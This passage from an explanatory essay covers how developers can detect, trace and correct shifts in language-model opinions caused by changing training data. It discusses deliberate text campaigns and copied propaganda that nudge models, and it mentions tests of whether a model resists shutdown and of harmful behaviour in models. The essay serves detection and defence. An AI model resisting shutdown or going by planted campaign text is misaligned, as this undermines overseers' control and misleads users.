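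| 75% | −1.2 points | −30.4 points |
| 90% | −8.7 points | −36.1 points |
| 100% | −12.1 points | −42.9 points |

A developer who tested this model only with reasoning on would have found almost no shift until harmful answers made up 90 percent of the data. With reasoning off, the shift was obvious at half that share. This is good evidence that developers should run the panel in both modes. The table doesn't show how much small contributions would shift a model, because the harmful answers were added in fine-tuning and at far higher shares than any campaign on the open web could supply.

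In a preliminary run covering seven tendencies, Kaplan found clear changes in two, but the overall score did not move. *Layer of Truth* gives a similar warning about relying on standard tests. In Churina and colleagues' experiments, false text changed many of a model's answers to factual questions and damaged its commonsense reasoning, while its results on alignment tests hardly changed. A developer therefore needs separate results for each subject. Testing frequent checkpoints also helps, because the model's factual answers often flipped within a short stretch of training.

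Another language model, the judge, usually has to score the written answers. Kaplan argues that a judge's biases mostly cancel out if it makes the same mistakes before and after the change. That fails if the developer upgrades the judge along with the model. If both trained on the same new crawl, the judge may share the model's new leaning and rate its answers as ordinary. The developer should keep an old judge, and save the old answers so that any new judge can score them alongside the new ones.

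### How many answers a test needs

Suppose two models answer a question about compost, and the developer wants to know whether the newer one recommends peat-free more often. The usual standard is a test that raises a false alarm 5 percent of the time when nothing has changed, and that detects a real change of the chosen size 80 percent of the time. The second figure is the test's *power*. The number of independent answers needed from each model is approximately

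n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two models' true rates, 1.96 comes from the 5 percent significance level, and 0.84 comes from the 80 percent power. When both rates are near 50 percent, the expression in square brackets is about 0.5, so detecting a change of 1 point takes about 7.85 × 0.5 / 0.01², or 39,000 answers from each model. A change of 5 points takes about 1,600. The number of answers needed is inversely proportional to the square of the change, so halving the change quadruples it. Answers vary less when the rate is near 0 or 100 percent, so detecting a rise from 5 to 6 percent takes only about 8,000 from each model.

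The answers also have to be independent. If a developer asks 100 questions 390 times each, the 39,000 answers measure the model's behaviour on those 100 questions very precisely, but they are closer to 100 observations as evidence about compost in general. Kaplan therefore treats a question and its six paraphrases as one unit. He cites Messing's finding that typical evaluations report standard errors 40 to 60 percent too small.

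If a panel covers 1,000 subjects and none of them has changed, testing each at the 5 percent level will still falsely flag about 50. One remedy is to divide the 5 percent by the number of tests, which keeps the chance of even one false alarm at about 5 percent but roughly triples the number of answers needed on each subject.

| Change to detect, near 50% | One subject tested | Each of 1,000 subjects tested |
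|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 39,000 | 120,000 |
| 2 points | 9,800 | 30,000 |
| 5 points | 1,600 | 4,800 |

At 120,000 answers per subject, 1,000 subjects would require 120 million answers from each model. Developers could collect fewer answers by testing every subject at the ordinary significance level, then retesting the flagged subjects with new questions. Two or three of the 50 false alarms would be flagged again. But if each round has 80 percent power, a real change has only a 64 percent chance of being flagged in both.

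Aggregate drift is easier to find than a thousand unrelated changes because the shifts point the same way. Suppose answers on 1,000 subjects each move 1 point towards the greener option. With 100 answers per subject from each model, chance typically produces a difference of 7 points on any one subject, which hides the shift. The average over all 1,000 subjects has a typical chance error of 0.22 points, so a 1-point shift stands out. This takes 100,000 answers from each model, fewer than the corrected test needs for a single subject.

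This works only if the developer decides in advance which answer counts as greener. A developer who chooses the direction after seeing the results can find a pattern in almost any noise. The panel should therefore include several plausible directions, such as trust in large companies, deference to governments or concern for animals, and the developer should count each as a separate test.

### What log-likelihoods save

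Detecting a small shift from written answers takes many samples, largely because each sample records only which answer the model wrote. A developer can instead read the model's probabilities directly and compute the log-likelihood margin between two competing claims, which is the difference between their log-probabilities. If a model would recommend peat-free compost 50 percent of the time and its successor 51 percent, thousands of written answers may not reveal the change, but comparing the probabilities directly would.

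The remaining variation is between questions, since the new model may move up by 6 points on one and down by 4 on another. If both models score the same questions, the developer can average the changes across questions, which largely cancels out differences in how the questions are worded. To detect an average change of δ when the changes have a standard deviation of σ, the developer needs about 7.85 × σ²/δ² questions, each scored once by each model. With δ at 1 point, that is about 200 questions if σ is 5 points and nearly 800 if σ is 10 points, both far below 39,000.

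Developers could also detect smaller shifts by averaging the margins by which a model prefers one answer over another, instead of counting wins and losses. Graf and colleagues tested each brand preference on 20 new comparisons and recorded which name the model preferred, so a single flip would change the score for that pair of brands by 5 points.

Log-likelihoods can't fully replace written answers. Outsiders often can't get them for a commercial model. They measure a preference between two fixed phrases, while a chatbot may qualify its answer or refuse to choose. If a model reasons before answering, its probabilities before the reasoning may differ greatly from those after it. The developer can use log-likelihoods to check many subjects with little compute, then collect written answers on those where the model seems to have shifted.

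### When two identical recipes give different models

Collecting more answers from a model reduces the uncertainty about that model, but two models trained in the same way will also differ by chance, because each starts from random parameters and reads the documents in a random order. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) measured the spread in prediction error across repeated training runs of small models. Varying the starting parameters alone, or the order alone, produced almost as much spread as varying both. Two models with the same starting parameters will therefore still differ by chance if their corpora differ, because changing the corpus also changes what the model reads at each step.

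This variation is often larger than the error that researchers report. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) repeated a fine-tuning run with different random seeds and found that variation between runs was roughly twice as large as the usual sampling variation.

Suppose the share of answers favouring peat-free compost has a standard deviation of 1 point between otherwise identical training runs. The difference between two runs then has a standard deviation of about 1.4 points, and asking more questions won't reduce it. Under a formula from *Memory or a Clock?* (2026), a paper on agents in simulated mazes, a developer would need 16 runs on the old corpus and 16 on the new one to attribute a 1-point change to the corpus with 80 percent power. A 2-point change would take four runs on each, which is still more than anyone could justify for the largest models.

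Developers can estimate the variation with less computation. *Signal and Noise* (2025) proposes using the last few checkpoints of a single run, whose scores fluctuate even though the model has nearly finished learning. Developers can also branch late in training. In *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025), researchers took a model with 1.6 billion parameters at the 90 percent mark and finished its training three times, on three separate sets of data. The average score over ten tests stayed between 55.5 and 55.7 percent, but on one commonsense test the three versions scored 64.8, 63.1 and 63.4 percent.

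A change of a point or two can therefore be ordinary variation on one subject but would be very unusual in a broad average. This is another reason to average over many subjects that share a direction. The branches shared nine tenths of their training, though, so complete runs probably differ more than the branches do. Chance could also move related subjects together within a run, which would make the average over 1,000 subjects less certain than the simple calculation suggests.

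### A reference model trained on older text

Developers can better isolate the effect of a new corpus by comparing the new model with one trained by the same recipe on an older corpus. Comparing it with the previous release mixes several causes, because developers usually change the corpus, the model's design and the post-training at the same time. *Train Once, Answer All* provides an example of a close match, in which the model with ten experiments in its data had a counterpart that was equivalent in all other relevant respects.

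A developer can use four small models to separate the effect of the corpus from that of post-training. The figures here for how often each model recommends peat-free compost are invented.

| | Old post-training | New post-training |
|---|---|---|
| Old corpus | 50% | 53% |
| New corpus | 52% | 55% |

Users would notice a rise from 50 to 55 percent between releases. Of those 5 points, 2 come from the corpus and 3 from post-training. If the figure with both changes were 60 percent instead, the changes would be reinforcing each other, and testing either one alone would not reveal this. Developers can afford to run such a test on small models, although the results may not fully apply to a large one.

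A rival's model is a poor reference for a developer checking whether its own model has shifted. Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency*, which argues for stronger disclosure rules, says it is an open secret that developers all rely on essentially the same body of public data for pretraining. If so, text that shifted one company's model would probably shift the others too, and comparing them would not reveal the change.

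An old reference also ages for reasons unrelated to drift. A model trained on text from 2024 will give outdated answers about who holds office, so the panel needs some questions whose answers should change and others whose answers shouldn't. Questions about compost fall between the two, since new trials could give people good reasons to change their advice.

### From a changed answer back to the documents

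Once the panel shows a change larger than ordinary variation, the developer can try to trace it. Three kinds of tool now work on large training runs, each suited to a different question.

*OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) matches a model's output with its training data, across trillions of tokens. It finds the longest passages that appear word for word in both and ranks the documents that contain them. The search is fast because it uses an index, so doubling the training data adds only about one step to a lookup. A match shows that the wording was in the training data, but not that it caused the output.

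TrackStar estimates the influence of training passages by comparing gradients. Its developers ran it on a corpus of more than 160 billion tokens without first narrowing down the candidates. This is a large advance on earlier methods, but Olmo 3's main pretraining mix is about 37 times larger than that corpus. They also found that as models and corpora grew, the passages TrackStar rated most influential more often stated the fact being traced, so its results may become easier to interpret at scale.

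Both tools need a question or an answer to start from. Nishida, Kiyomaru and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining*, removed that requirement. They measure how much an example moved the model towards the parameters it finally reached. If θₜ is the model before an update and θ* is the finished model, the influence of the batch of text used in that update is

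‖θ* − θₜ‖² − ‖θ* − θₜ₊₁‖²

One measure gives each training update a score, which is positive when the update brought the model closer to its final state. Researchers divide this score among the examples in the batch. They applied the measure to 18 training runs of the Pythia family, whose checkpoints are public, without retraining any models. Literary text moved the models towards their final state more strongly early in training, and text about science and technology did so later.

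A developer could use such a measure to find unexpectedly influential kinds of text on subjects that no panel covers. But it measures changes in the model's parameters, so a group of documents can score highly without affecting any opinion. The estimates also vary in accuracy. On a model with 70 million parameters, their correlation with the exact values was 0.62 near the start of training and 0.95 late in the run.

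Aggregate drift is difficult to detect with any method that ranks individual documents. If 10,000 posts each contributed equally to a 2-point shift, the top 100 would account for only 0.02 points. Removing them would make no measurable difference, so the developer might wrongly conclude that the posts had no effect. A better approach is to add up the estimated influence of whole groups, such as all comments, all retailers or all documents that favour one side, and then test the groups with the largest totals.

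A developer can test whether a group of posts caused a shift by training the model again without them. The developer also needs a control run that leaves out the same amount of other text on the same subject, because removing any text about compost, for example, may change the model's answers about compost. If the shift disappears only when the suspected posts are missing, they probably caused it. Starting these runs from a late checkpoint can save compute, and each run should be repeated several times to allow for chance. If two groups of text have an effect only together, removing either one will eliminate it, so the developer should also try removing both and compare the results.

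*Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (2026) argues that researchers should judge attribution by how useful it is for decisions about training data, and that attribution's distinctive contribution is explanation. For drift, a ranking of training data is useful if it helps the developer decide which data to try removing first.

### What outsiders can check

No leading developer appears to publish regular records of how the stances in its training data shift, or how its models' answers to a fixed set of questions change between releases. Companies sometimes investigate a problem after it appears, as Anthropic did when it traced bad behaviour in Claude to stories about evil AI. The Allen Institute goes further by releasing Olmo's data and checkpoints, so anyone with enough computing power can run the checks described here.

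Outsiders can at least run panels on released models. Kaplan describes a study in which Kirgis and colleagues tested ChatGPT-5 twice, two months apart, under the same model name, and found that the balance of harmful and helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed. Such tests can reveal a change, but without access to the corpus an outsider can't tell whether web text, post-training or some other adjustment caused it.

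The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) sets out what the summary must contain. For text, the developer selects one of three very broad size ranges, the largest of which covers anything above 10 trillion tokens. The template does not require the exact mix of sources, and it has no field for stance or for changes in balance. It covers how developers remove illegal content, but not how they weight what remains.

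The most promising field is where a developer lists the top 10 percent of the domains it has crawled, ranked by amount of content. Comparing these lists over time could show that certain news sites had dropped out or that others had grown. But the field covers only the developer's own crawling, and ready-made collections such as Common Crawl go under a different heading. A list of large domains would also miss text spread across many small sites, such as copies of Chinese state news.

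The summaries contain less than the template requests. AIAL, a research group in Dublin that grades them, reported in August 2026 that no developer had named the specific websites it crawls. *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* adds that most developers mention Common Crawl without saying which version they used, so outsiders can't examine the same pages. *GPAI Training Transparency* reports that by December AIAL had found 80 summaries and believed 46 models still lacked one. Small open projects such as Pleias and Apertus earned the best grades. The OpenAI and Anthropic summaries it had graded received a C or C+ for transparency and a D+ for usefulness.

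Maynard, in *What the EU AI Act's Training-Data Summaries Do and Don't Reveal*, points out that the summaries for GPT-5.5 and SmolLM3, an open model with only 3 billion parameters, both list the largest size category for training data. Nobody audits the answers, and no official registry collects them. The summaries can show whether a company used its customers' data or synthetic text, but a corpus could change from balanced to lopsided on a hundred subjects without changing any of the answers.

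Enforcement may improve this somewhat. The Commission can impose fines of up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and developers must update a summary when they train a model on substantial new data. The EU's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. California has a similar law, which the AI company xAI is challenging in court. It requires only high-level summaries, according to *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026). Both laws mainly help people find out whether a company used their work. Detecting drift would require developers to publish the share of training data on each subject and from each source, in the same form for every release.

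### Correcting a shift

The simplest way for a developer to reverse a shift is to reweight the next corpus. Suppose 600 of 1,000 documents favour peat-free compost, and the developer wants an even split. Giving each of the 600 a weight of two thirds makes them count as 400, equal to the other side. The developer could instead count each of the other 400 documents one and a half times. Reducing the weight of the 600 means the model learns less from them about soil, watering and prose, while repeating documents from the 400 makes the model more likely to memorise them.

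Reweighting by document counts may overshoot or fall short, because counts don't predict beliefs exactly. A developer can instead adjust the weights during training. In one experiment in *Train Once, Answer All*, an algorithm measured the probability a model assigned to certain invented facts every 1,000 steps, then made those facts more or less frequent in later training text. At the end, the probability measure was 0.05, against a target of 0.08. The same method could keep a model's belief about compost near a chosen level. However, the experiment taught a model facts that were new to it, and nobody has shown that the method works for thousands of contested subjects at once.

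When the shift comes from copies of a known campaign, the developer can remove those copies and keep the text that independent writers produced. This is easier to defend than reweighting by opinion because it counts repeated copies of a text only once.

Removing documents from the next corpus does not change a model already in use. Retraining that model from scratch is the most reliable remedy and the most expensive. Going back to an earlier checkpoint helps only if the unwanted text arrived late in training. In ordinary pretraining, developers shuffle the documents, so the text is spread through the whole run and no clean checkpoint exists. With continual pretraining, the developer can return to the model from before the update and train it again on a different mixture of data.

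Further training on corrective text takes less compute, but its effect may fade if more training follows. Tian and Rizoiu found that a model can give the right answers again and still fail to use them. After any correction, the developer should therefore test tasks that depend on the belief, with reasoning on and off, and avoid relying on the questions used to design the correction.

Churina and colleagues tried a more direct repair, copying internal activations from a clean model into a corrupted one while it processed a question. This restored up to 56.8 percent of the flipped beliefs. The method requires the clean model's activations, so it is more useful for finding where in the model a change occurred than for fixing a product.

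### Who chooses the baseline

Correcting a shift requires a target, and whoever chooses it decides what the model will tell many people. Returning to last year's corpus treats last year's opinions as correct. Dividing the data evenly between views gives a fringe claim the same weight as a well-supported one. Matching public opinion requires choosing which public to match. Deferring to experts works better for questions of fact, such as the yield of tomatoes, than for questions of value, such as how much a peat bog matters. There is no neutral corpus to return to, so the developer's correction also influences the model, probably far more than any gardener does.

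Kaplan avoided much of this difficulty by using only questions with an acceptable answer that no reasonable reviewer would dispute. That rule is sensible for testing whether a model resists being shut down, but it excludes most of the subjects on which people publish nudges. A panel limited to questions with undisputed answers would miss a slow change in how a model discusses immigration or eating meat.

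The objection applies less to detection than to correction. A developer needs only the earlier measurement to report that answers moved from 50 to 55 percent, and people who disagree about compost can accept the same number. The developer still has to choose the subjects and define each side. Those choices would be easier to challenge if the developer published part of the panel, fixed the directions and thresholds before looking at results, and let outsiders propose questions.

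If the new text on a subject reflects real disagreement, a developer could also use post-training to teach the model to describe the disagreement and its evidence instead of repeating the majority view. Someone would still have to decide which subjects to treat this way, because a chatbot that presented two sides on everything would mislead people about settled facts.

If developers don't correct a shift, the outcome depends on who published the most text and how that text was filtered. Leaving the shift alone may be better when it reflects new evidence or an honest change of mind, but not when it comes from copied propaganda or the withdrawal of independent publishers. The removal test can help developers distinguish these cases by identifying which documents caused the shift, but it can't show whether their influence was legitimate.
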